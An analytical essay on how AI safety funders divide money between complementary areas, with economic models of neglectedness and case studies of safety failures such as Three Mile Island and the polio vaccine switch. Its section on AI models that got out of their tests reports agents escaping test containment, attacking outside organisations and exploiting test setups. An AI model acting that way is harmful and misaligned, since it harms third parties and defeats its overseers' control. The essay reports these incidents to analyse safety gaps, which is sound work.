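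An easier way to coordinate is to publish what still needs funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed how much organisations could use beyond Tallinn's money. The database at grantmaking.ai is meant to do this for the whole field. Its trial round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91, which left at least 58 endorsed projects for other donors to consider.

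Such lists help donors avoid funding the same project. They are less useful for finding neglected areas, because they contain only projects that somebody has already proposed. If nobody has started an organisation to check how DNA firms screen their customers, the lists won't show that this work is missing. Manifund has also built Trace, a database of past grants, which could in principle show how funding is divided between areas. However, it relies mostly on AI to label the areas, and its totals are guesses for funders that don't report them.

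### One dominant funder

A single large funder can avoid coordination failure. If Ann has $200 million in the second example and Beth has nothing, Ann will fund both areas, because together they add 24 points, while spending the $200 million on nets would add 22. She doesn't have to wait for another funder, and she can see at once if one area is falling behind.

Coefficient has some of these advantages. It supports technical research, security, policy and biosecurity. Its thematic teams plan for a range of dates by which AI might arrive, while another team prepares for it to arrive within a few years. Coefficient can also pay for a large programme from the start. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. That grant is more than twice the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole round. When work needs a lot of funding before it becomes useful, one grant of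 that size may achieve more than twenty uncoordinated donors could.

A dominant funder doesn't eliminate free-riding, though. In the first example, Ann would still stop at one grant in each area, however much money she had, because the next one costs nine points and is worth only seven to her. She doesn't count the benefit to everyone else. Coefficient also funds many other causes, from global health to farm animals, and says it will continue to reject good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones.

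The main drawback of having one dominant funder is that its mistakes affect the whole field. If Ann wrongly believed that nothing could be done about misuse, she would put both grants into alignment, and the chance of survival would be 40% instead of 49%. Several large funders would rarely all overlook the same area if they made their mistakes independently. But if they all followed the same advice, they would add little protection, like safeguard layers that fail together.

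Small funders can correct some of these mistakes by acting as scouts. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four individuals with grant budgets gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group, in 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which then received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this success for a fundraising appeal, so it doesn't show how often scouts are right, but it does show that a small donor can start something that a large one later wants to support.

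If Coefficient left an area entirely, though, the smaller funders couldn't replace it. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million is only about 6% of what Coefficient expects to commit. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls for other donors to enter the field, and Coefficient advises other major donors on their giving. Those donors will make the field less dependent on one fortune, but they will do less to correct Coefficient's blind spots if they also adopt its opinions.

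Staff time also limits a dominant funder. Coefficient says a shortage of it is the main thing preventing it from doing more. In response, it now requires only one person besides the grant's investigator to approve a typical grant, and it once approved $10 million within 12 days of a first conversation. Speed is valuable if AI is advancing fast, but this process leaves fewer people to check whether a grant duplicates another or leaves complementary work neglected.

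Funders can have blind spots because of their financial interests as well as ignorance. A foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company's shares may be slow to support campaigns to stop that company's work. By default, Coefficient gives the shares it acquires through its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, to keep its policy grants independent of those shares. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do either, because its money comes from its stake in OpenAI. By Manifund's estimates, it is already the second-largest funder in the field.

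A fund with several donors and a dozen evaluators can still depend on one company to process its grants. In 2026 the company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended, after disputes over which projects were eligible. It has since formed a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on contested grants, but their opinions aren't binding. An applicant the company turns down needs another funder with its own money and its own way of paying it out.

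## Neglectedness when problems are complements

A donor who knows how other funders divide their money can look for the areas they have left short. A common tool for this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, at the organisation that later became Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a group that gives careers advice, breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

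- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness depends only on W, the resources an area already has, and is proportional to 1/W. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million but only 0.1% for a field with $1 billion.

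The formula is true by definition. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that multiplying strictly defined factors gives expected value, and that this probably isn't how people use the framework. They are more likely to look up an area's budget, see that it is small, and infer that more money would do a lot of good. That inference works only if tractability isn't also lower in areas with smaller budgets.

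### Logarithmic returns

When returns are logarithmic, every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, and tractability stays constant. If progress is X = a log W, where W is resources, the marginal return is a/W, so a field with $10 million gets ten times as much from the next dollar as an otherwise similar field with $100 million. If returns are constant instead, so that X = W, tractability is proportional to W and exactly cancels the neglectedness term, 1/W. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, conclude that a high 1/W intuitively favours extra work only when returns diminish, which makes neglectedness a stand-in for diminishing returns.

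Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who gave the framework its mathematical form, argues that we should expect logarithmic returns in research. Suppose a field's ten easiest problems cost $1 million to solve, the next ten cost $10 million and the next ten $100 million. If researchers start with the easiest, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each batch brings the same benefit for ten times as much money as the one before. The argument also requires that no single discovery is far more important than the others. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States grew roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially.

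He expects the pattern to break down at the beginning and end of a field. One study he cites compared the number of leading contributors with the total number of contributors, and found that the first grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. If a young field such as AI safety follows the square root, an area with a hundredth of another's funding has ten times its marginal return, rather than the hundred times implied by logarithmic growth.

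*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014) also gives a reason to think tractability varies less than the other factors. In its model, tractability equals p/ln(y/z), where z is the money spent so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches y. If there is an even chance of success by the time spending has grown tenfold, tractability is 0.22. If an even chance takes a thousandfold increase, it is 0.07. A problem that may need a hundred times as much work is therefore still a third as tractable. By similar reasoning, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* treats it as a very strong claim that one cause is 100 times as tractable as another. Anyone who makes that claim must think that one cause is unusually easy, that nobody has a feasible plan for the other, or that returns are far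 from logarithmic. Returns are far from logarithmic when a problem has a strict weakest link, because the tractability of everything except the bottleneck is zero.

### Neglectedness under three aggregation rules

Suppose work against misuse has $100 million and alignment research has $400 million, so misuse is four times as neglected. If the two are perfect substitutes with constant returns, safety is a₁x + a₂y, where x and y are the amounts spent on misuse and alignment, and a₁ and a₂ are what a dollar achieves in each. The next dollar for misuse adds a₁ regardless of how much has already been spent, so where it should go depends on a₁ and a₂, not on the current budgets.

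Now suppose that survival is a product of powers of spending:

S = c × x^α × y^β

The marginal return on misuse work is then αS/x, and the return on alignment research is βS/y. The exponents are the tractabilities, since 1% more money for misuse work raises survival by α%. If the exponents are equal, neglectedness ranks the areas correctly, and an extra dollar for misuse work raises survival four times as much as one for alignment research.

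S appears in both returns, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if a third area such as regulation collapsed, all AI safety work would become less valuable compared with other causes, as with any risk outside a donor's budget.

The product of powers can be accurate only over a limited range. With enough spending, it would put the chance of survival above 100%, and it puts the chance at zero if any area has no money, which exaggerates the value of the first grants to a tiny field. Ordinary institutions usually provide some protection even without dedicated funding. If hospitals, police and customs officers already do as much against a danger as $99 million of dedicated work would, and dedicated funders spend $1 million, the next dollar achieves what it would in a field with $100 million. A donor who looked only at the $1 million would overestimate the return a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours usually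 counts only direct spending when scoring neglectedness and corrects for indirect effort by lowering the tractability score, so a donor who uses the spending figure without that correction makes this mistake.

Under a strict weakest link, safety is the smaller of a₁x and a₂y, where x and y are spending on the two areas and a₁ and a₂ are the protection each dollar buys. With $400 million spent on alignment and $100 million on misuse, misuse is the bottleneck if a dollar buys the same protection in both areas. But if a dollar for alignment buys only a twentieth as much, the $400 million protects no better than $20 million of misuse work, and alignment is the bottleneck. Alignment would then need another $1.6 billion before extra spending on misuse improved safety.

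The constant-elasticity formula from Cornes and Hartley covers all three rules. With equal weights, the return on a dollar in area i is proportional to aᵢ^ρ / Wᵢ^(1−ρ). The table shows the ratio of the return on a dollar spent against misuse to the return on a dollar spent on alignment.

| Rule | A dollar buys equal protection in both | A dollar for alignment buys a twentieth as much |
|---|---|---|
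| Sum (ρ = 1) | 1 | 20 |
| Product of equal powers (ρ = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 16 | 0.8 |
| Strict weakest link (ρ = −∞) | Only misuse counts | Only alignment counts |

The neglectedness ratio is 4 in every cell, but it is the right ratio only in the row for a product of powers. When ρ is below zero, an area can deserve more money because money achieves little there, which leaves its protection low. To rank areas she believes are strong complements, a donor therefore needs to know how much protection each budget has produced, not just its size.

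### The best place to give, or a hopeless one

Two donors can disagree about whether to fund the same neglected complement. One may think it is the best place to give because it is holding back all the other areas. The other may think giving there is hopeless unless others join in, because her grant alone can't bring the area up to the level it needs. They may both be right, because the first is comparing areas within AI safety and the second is comparing AI safety with other causes. For example, a grant for work on misuse could be the best one available in AI safety and still do less good than a grant for malaria nets.

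Under the product of powers, the exponents determine whether neglect makes a gift more or less valuable in the second comparison. If only one area is short of money, its return is proportional to x^(α−1), which rises as x falls if α is below 1. If both areas shrink together, each area's return is proportional to their common size to the power α + β − 1, so it rises only if α + β is below 1. The table gives the first area's return on another unit, with c set to 1 and equal exponents. The units are arbitrary, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

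| Spending on the two areas | Exponents of 0.3 | Exponents of 0.8 | Exponents of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 1.2 | 32 | 1,500 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.05 | 13 | 15,000 |

With exponents of 0.3, a gift to a neglected area is worth more than a gift to a well-funded one, whatever the state of the other area. With exponents of 0.8, the neglected area is an excellent place to give if its complement has money and a poor one if it doesn't. With exponents of 1.5, returns increase within each area, as they do below a threshold, so a lone donor achieves far less in a small area than in a large one.

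Suppose that two existential risks are independent and that doubling the money spent on either one halves it. If both budgets shrink in proportion, the return on extra money for each area rises as long as the other area's risk is below two-thirds. Above that level, the return falls, because the other risk will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, divided equally between the two risks, puts each at about 9%, so neglect is a reason to give even if nobody else does. Soares's 90% chance of ruin, divided the same way, puts each at 68%, just high enough to give a donor reason to wait for partners.

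A donor should count the other area's budget as the money it will have by the time the danger arrives, not what it has today. In the column with exponents of 0.8, a donor looking at two neglected areas should value her grant at 0.8 if nobody else will fund either one, but at 32 if another funder is about to spend 100 on the complement. A forecast of that funder's plans would help her more than an exact figure for present spending. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other people's funding won't respond to a donor's gift, but says that new work can attract money to an area or displace it.

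Under a strict weakest-link model, the pessimistic reading is true when two areas tie for last place, because improving one achieves nothing until somebody improves the other.

### The principle of proportionality

In *The Precipice*, Ord starts with how the whole world should divide its resources. His principle of proportionality is that each risk should receive resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or we have no idea which is more tractable. A single donor should then move the world's spending towards that ideal. Suppose loss of control carries a 15% risk and receives $350 million, while misuse carries a 5% risk and receives $50 million. A donor with $50 million should give it all to misuse, the smaller risk, because misuse would still have only 22% of the money but 25% of the combined risk.

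Ord credits the principle to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote but gives no argument for it. Critics of his chapter traced it to what they believed was the original essay and found only a conjecture. There, Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who knows how valuable each problem is, but not how difficult, should work on all of them at once, dividing resources in proportion to their benefits. He says he saw no easy way to analyse the idea.

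His later essay comes closer to a proof. In it, one funder pays for all the work on a problem, and once z dollars have been spent, another dollar has a chance k/z of bringing the solution this year. If having the solution a year early is worth B and unspent money earns interest at rate i, the funder should keep spending until kB/z = i. Total spending is then z = kB/i, which is proportional to B for problems with the same k. The principle therefore follows from logarithmic returns and equal tractability, though the critics were right that the book doesn't justify it.

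They also doubted that tractability is equal. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and the remaining obstacles are mostly in engineering and policy, whereas nobody knows what solving alignment would involve. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, even a hundredfold difference in the work required might change tractability only threefold, but that is enough to make the example's three-to-one split equal.

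The principle needs adjusting when the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. If each doubling of money cuts every risk by the same proportion, the best plan divides money in proportion to r/(1 − r), where r is the remaining risk. With remaining risks of 50% and 20%, the larger risk gets four times as much money as the smaller, instead of two and a half times. With 5% and 2%, the adjustment barely matters. The principle fails under a strict weakest link, where the best plan protects equally against every risk, so most of the money goes where protection costs most.

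### Other objections

A donor can make an area look neglected by choosing its boundaries. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. *ITN 201* describes the worse error of defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when adding up its funding. For example, someone might count every possible engineered pandemic towards the importance of AI misuse but only grants for DNA screening towards its funding.

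An area can also be small because informed people examined it and decided that it wasn't worth more. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have neglected an area for bad reasons, but thinks this is usually the case because society is so inefficient at doing good. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes a model of the opposite case, in which policymakers divide a fixed budget perfectly by their own values, so the last dollar brings them the same benefit from every risk, whatever the size of its budget. A philanthropist can do better than they do only where she values the outcome more, for instance because she cares more about future generations. A donor who shares Coefficient's values and information should therefore expect no special gains from an area that Coefficient has examined and kept small, though a donor who disagrees has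 more reason to look there.

In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes looking for neglected animals to help and finding baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Apparently nobody was working on them. He first thought this was an advantage, but came to see it as a disadvantage too, because starting work on a new cause has set-up costs.

MacAskill and colleagues propose replacing neglectedness with leverage, which also works when returns are constant or increasing. Leverage is the progress that the next dollar would bring, divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole solution. If a problem would take $1 billion to solve, the average $1 million solves 0.1% of it. If the next $1 million would solve 0.3%, leverage is 3. With constant returns it is always 1, and below a threshold it can be close to zero. Leverage is a better measure in principle, but it depends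 on the total cost of a solution, which for alignment is even harder to estimate than present spending.

### The present split

Coefficient's 2025 commitments of $351 million to technical work and $65 million to biosecurity are the closest published figures for spending on alignment and on preventing misuse. If the chance of survival were the product of these two sums, each raised to the same power, the next dollar for biosecurity would raise it 5.4 times as much as the next dollar for technical work.

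That figure is fragile. Health authorities, DNA firms and other institutions quite possibly provide as much protection against misuse as another $286 million of grants would, in which case the difference would vanish. Counting AI companies' spending on alignment would move the ratio in the opposite direction, but nobody has a reliable total for it. Some of the $351 million pays for security, which guards against both dangers.

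Allocating money in proportion to risk gives some independent support for shifting it towards misuse. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment, so spending on the two should be roughly equal if they are equally tractable. But the weapons category includes cyberattacks, which biosecurity grants don't prevent, and the survey also counted disasters far smaller than extinction. A donor who thinks loss of control is five times as likely as misuse to cause extinction would think the present split is about right. One who agrees with Soares that the technical problem is far from solved might think alignment is still the bottleneck, despite its larger budget.

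Governance has no separate funding total to put into the formula, and a total might be misleading anyway. If campaigns lack political support rather than money, governance could be the most neglected area relative to its importance and still be a poor place for the next grant.

Money and people may themselves be complements, which the framework can hide. 80,000 Hours scores an area by whichever resource is more plentiful, so one with $10 billion and 1,000 staff counts as crowded even though it may badly need researchers. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of money times the square root of staff. Manifund's figures imply that annual AI safety funding will grow about 3.2-fold between 2025 and 2026. If the number of researchers didn't change, the return on another dollar would fall by 44% and the return on another researcher would rise by 80%. Donors would then have good reason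 to pay for training, and someone choosing between joining the field and donating to it would have more reason to join.

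## Safety programmes undone by a neglected pathway

Funding figures can show that an area is neglected, but not whether the neglect will do harm. Four well-known safety programmes offer some evidence on that. In each, people worked hard to block one pathway to failure, and the failure came by another. The questions for each case are what the programme guarded and at what cost, whether anybody had warned of the other pathway, why people neglected it, and what the earlier work was still worth afterwards. The last question tests the weakest-link view most directly, because under a strict weakest link, guarding the first pathway achieves nothing while the second stays open.

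### Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. In the 1970s American regulators and manufacturers prepared above all for the sudden break of a huge pipe. In a description of safety research from that decade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists loss of coolant as one of some 47 events that could start an accident, and says it was receiving the major attention. Much of the testing took place at LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho and the subject of GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976). LOFT's first tests simulated large breaks. By about 1980 the reactor cost $50 million a year to run, according to the OECD LOFT Project (1990).

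In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators didn't realise this because the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core was left without water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need For Change* (1979) that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

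The commission found a long list of warnings.

| Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The Reactor Safety Study found small breaks much likelier than large ones, and able to do the same damage | NRC made no systematic use of the study |
| In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there also interfered with the pumps | NRC published the incident as a "valve malfunction" and didn't mention the operators |
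| More than a year before the accident, an engineer at another utility analysed the misleading readings | The manufacturer and NRC received his analysis but didn't alert the plants |
| In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake | NRC didn't alert the plants |
| Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the manufacturer urged clear new instructions | The operators received none |
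| An NRC inspector pressed the Davis-Besse problem on his superiors for about five months | He reached two of the commissioners a week before the accident |

Regulators had asked what the worst equipment failure would be, and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything less. But a large break happens so fast that only machines can respond, while a small one develops slowly and has to be managed by people who understand what is happening. Preparing for large breaks therefore did little to prepare operators for small ones. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also blamed the licensing rules, which required companies to analyse single failures but not two independent failures together. Equipment labelled "safety-related" had to meet strict standards. The relief valve didn't have the label because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and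 the second valve didn't have it because the relief valve was in front.

The earlier work kept most of its value. Engineers had installed the emergency pumps to handle a loss of coolant, and the pumps would have handled the small leak too. The containment building and the cooling system held nearly all the dangerous material. At most 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 500,000 times as much stayed in the cooling system. The commission estimated 0.7 extra cancer deaths among two million people, so there may have been none. The financial loss was much worse, between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owners could repair the plant, and they never restarted the damaged reactor.

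Money for the guarded pathway had paid for the expensive test reactor, whose large-break tests showed that emergency cooling worked. The reactor was also useful for studying the neglected pathway, but nobody used it for that until after the accident, when its staff ran 25 more tests on small breaks, multiple failures and other slow accidents.

### Yellow fever

Early in the twentieth century, yellow fever seemed to depend on a single species of mosquito that breeds in water jars and cisterns around houses. The American army attacked the mosquito in Havana, and yellow fever deaths there fell from 310 in 1900 to 18 in 1901 and none in 1902. From 1916 the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate the disease throughout the Americas. Its experts believed that the virus survived only in a few large cities, where births and immigration kept supplying people without immunity. They thought that clearing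 the mosquitoes from those cities would make the disease die out everywhere else. Six of the foundation's researchers died of yellow fever between 1921 and 1930.

In 1932 Fred Soper, who ran the foundation's work in Brazil, investigated an outbreak in a rural valley and found none of the usual mosquitoes. Further research showed that the virus also circulates among monkeys, carried by mosquitoes that live in the treetops. People who work in the forest can catch it and bring it back to a city. Controlling mosquitoes in cisterns could not break that cycle, so the virus could not be eradicated with any method then available.

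There had been warnings here too. In 1907 the Colombian doctor Roberto Franco studied patients who seemed to have caught yellow fever in the forest, and in 1914 Andrew Balfour published "The wild monkey as a reservoir for the virus of yellow fever" in *The Lancet*. Experts understandably gave such reports little weight because their theory had worked in Havana and Panama. Evidence from the forest was also hard to get, since few doctors worked there and scientists did not manage to infect monkeys in a laboratory until 1927. The neglect is easier to excuse than at Three Mile Island because it came more from a lack of knowledge than from a failure to act on it.

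The campaign failed completely to eradicate yellow fever, and more money for the cities would not have changed that, but it protected people in cities very well. Brazil has recorded no outbreak spread by the urban mosquito since 1942, and a vaccine from the 1930s has helped. Between 2016 and 2018 the virus spread from the forests of south-eastern Brazil and caused more than 2,000 confirmed cases and over 700 deaths, but it didn't start to circulate in the cities as it had a century before.

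### Polio and the vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It has helped cut polio cases by more than 99.9% since 1988, but where few people are immune, the vaccine virus can spread from child to child and regain the ability to paralyse. By 2015, type 2, one of the three types of polio, no longer existed in the wild, but type 2 virus from the vaccine still caused outbreaks. So within two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine without type 2.

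In *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, Sutter called the 2016 switch a major achievement by the polio programme. Eight years later, in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) called it a failure. After the switch, outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016. The programme spent over $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. An earlier draft of the evaluation, which the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2024) put on its website for public comment, called the switch "an unqualified failure".

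Molodecky and Sutter describe the rise in cases as tenfold. Because the second period is longer, the annual rate rose about eightfold, from 50 cases to a little over 400. These figures exclude the 200 to 400 people a year whom the old vaccine paralysed directly, without any outbreak. If type 2 caused a third of those cases, the switch spared roughly 70 to 130 people a year, far fewer than the roughly 360 extra outbreak cases a year.

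Planners had foreseen this pathway. They knew that the first two years would be critical, and they expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that. They wanted every country to introduce an injected vaccine before the switch. This vaccine contains killed virus, so it can't start an outbreak. They had secured only 233 million doses, about half of what they needed, and went ahead anyway. An expert working group had reviewed the readiness criteria in September 2015 and unanimously recommended keeping to the planned date (WHO, 2015).

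For two years the gamble seemed to have worked, since only four countries had outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo didn't.

| Year after the switch | Children paralysed | Countries with cases | Doses of type 2 vaccine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 7 | About 110 million |
| 4 | 544 | 21 | About 110 million |
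| 5 | Over 1,000 | 24 | Over 400 million |
| 6 | 758 | 20 | |
| 7 | 601 | 20 | |

Cases rose more than sixfold in the fourth year, but the number of doses hardly changed because the programme was running short. It had built a stockpile of 519 million doses instead of the 750 million it first planned. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because of rules meant to prevent the virus from escaping from factories. The programme therefore couldn't quickly order more, and the safeguard against factory escapes made another pathway harder to block.

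The main way to stop type 2 virus from spreading is to give children live type 2 vaccine, but this also created new outbreaks, because the vaccine can start one if too few children receive it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 26 separate strains appeared in eight years, and 22 of them came from vaccine used inside the country.

Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame slow, small and poorly run responses, and leaders who failed to see how serious the problem was becoming. Nobody had defined in advance what would count as failure or scheduled a review for the second or third year. Health workers also treated vaccine-derived polio as less urgent than the wild virus, although it paralyses children in the same way. The pathway had a plan and a budget, so "underestimated" describes it better than "neglected".

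Molodecky and Sutter judge the switch by its outcome because eradication is "an all-or-nothing goal". But the earlier work still benefited children, since the fall of more than 99.9% in polio cases largely held. Routine vaccination also mattered. In Egypt, which vaccinated over 95% of its children, type 2 virus circulated for about two years without paralysing anyone.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's managers had been watching the injury rate, which measures harm to individual workers, mostly from accidents such as falls. They paid much less attention to process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigators who found "serious deficiencies"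 in the refinery's process safety programme. Their report is CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The refinery had been warned by the deaths of 23 workers in the previous 30 years and by many releases of hazardous materials. Little changed, partly because of money. CBS News reported that BP ordered a 25% budget cut soon after acquiring the refinery, and that the investigators thought cost-cutting had left the site open to a catastrophe. The waste system included a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air. According to the CSB, all 15 of the dead were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to that drum. Moving the trailers would have saved those people even if the explosion had still happened.

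The other reason was the choice of measure. Minor injuries happen often enough for a manager to see a trend within a year, while a refinery can go for decades without a major explosion. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, made a similar mistake by focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

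This case supports the weakest-link view the least of the four. A worker whom a new handrail saved from a broken leg in 2003 benefited from it whether or not the refinery later exploded. The benefits of preventing falls and preventing explosions are close to additive, so neglecting one hardly changes the value of the other. The harm came from treating the injury rate as a measure of all safety. An AI developer would make the same error if it took a drop in rude chatbot answers as evidence that nobody could use the model to build a weapon.

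Companies may still fail to guard a pathway after an accident reveals it. According to the CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), the agency's report on a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio cites Texas City again.

### Smallpox, which had nowhere to hide

In 1967, when the World Health Organization began its final campaign against smallpox, the disease infected more than 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, a sixth of what the polio programme has spent responding to type 2 outbreaks since 2016, before allowing for inflation. Smallpox was easier to defeat than yellow fever or polio because, among other reasons, it caused a visible rash, so health workers could find nearly every case. The most important reason was that the virus lived only in people, whereas yellow fever can also survive in monkeys.

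The smallpox virus did survive in laboratories. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died a month later. Her mother also caught it but recovered. Investigators never settled how the virus had reached Parker. Laboratories were already a known pathway for infection. In 1966 another photographer at the same medical school had been the first patient in an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox, and in 1973 an infection at a London laboratory led to two deaths.

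The escape didn't undo the campaign, because doctors traced and vaccinated the two women's contacts and the outbreak ended there. About 75 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s. Health officials could list them and persuade each one to destroy its samples or hand them over, and since the 1980s only two have officially kept any. Eradication is a weakest-link problem, because one surviving source can restart the disease. It succeeded with smallpox because officials could deal with every remaining source, whereas they couldn't eliminate the virus carried by the monkeys.

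### AI models that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own systems had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The systems had been taking part in a security test, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

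Other disclosures followed. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Later that month, OpenAI said that an agent had got past limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

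The safeguards that developers describe most often, such as refusals, output filters and limits on who may use a model, are meant for models that customers can reach. Testing takes place before most of these safeguards are in use, and testers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute did so when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with the filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs. That test was entirely simulated, so nobody outside was harmed. If a test has a real connection to the internet, the barriers around the test environment may be the only safeguard left.

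Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree had already included failure of containment as one of its six conditions. In 2024, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* described a model that discovered an exercise in a security test was broken and used a mistake in the set-up to get the answer anyway. The model stayed inside OpenAI's test system, which makes the episode a fairly close parallel to Davis-Besse.

Test environments were therefore a known pathway that developers guarded too lightly. The strongest evidence is that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were responsible. A developer watching its tests closely should have found the attack before the victim announced it. But developers run these tests to discover dangerous behaviour, and a model that attacks outsiders during a test might have done the same after release, when many more copies would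 have been running. The incidents also fell far short of a catastrophe.

The incidents did interrupt other safety work. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Secure test environments and research on dangerous abilities are therefore complements, since a developer that can't contain its tests may have to stop running them. As with the Birmingham laboratory and the live polio vaccine, the danger came from the safety work itself. People may overlook such pathways more easily because they are looking for threats from elsewhere.

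### The disasters that didn't happen

These cases were all chosen because something went wrong, which limits what can be learned from them. Every disaster happens through some pathway that people failed to block, so an inquiry will nearly always find one. Suppose 100 safety programmes each have ten lightly guarded pathways, and each pathway has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. About ten disasters will occur, and a historian who studies them will find a neglected pathway behind every one. She may conclude that neglect is deadly, although about 990 of the 1,000 neglected pathways did no harm.

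The record is skewed towards failures because disasters are investigated in detail. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* reports that the Texas City investigators interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Nobody does that for a refinery that neglected process safety and was lucky. Nuclear power provides a rare example of neglect that didn't lead to disaster. Loss of coolant received most of the research attention, yet none of the other 46 or so kinds of starting event on NRC's list has destroyed a commercial reactor core in the United States since Three Mile Island. Those events weren't entirely neglected, since safety reports had to analyse them, but concentrating on one kind of accident was less reckless than Three Mile Island alone would suggest.

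Warnings are subject to the same bias. Somebody foresaw the danger in every case, but large organisations receive warnings about many things, and an inquiry is much more likely to see a memo that proved right than one that proved wrong. To know whether the engineer's memo about the pumps deserved special attention in 1978, one would have to read the other memos that the same people received that year.

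Selection has a different effect on the question of whether earlier work kept its value. These cases are among the worst outcomes that neglected pathways have produced, yet the earlier work usually kept much of its value. This is evidence against a strict weakest link in ordinary safety programmes, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. In each case most people survived, so somebody could still benefit from the containment building or the cleared cisterns. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to benefit or hold an inquiry, so history can't contain an example of the kind of failure for which the weakest-link view is most plausible.

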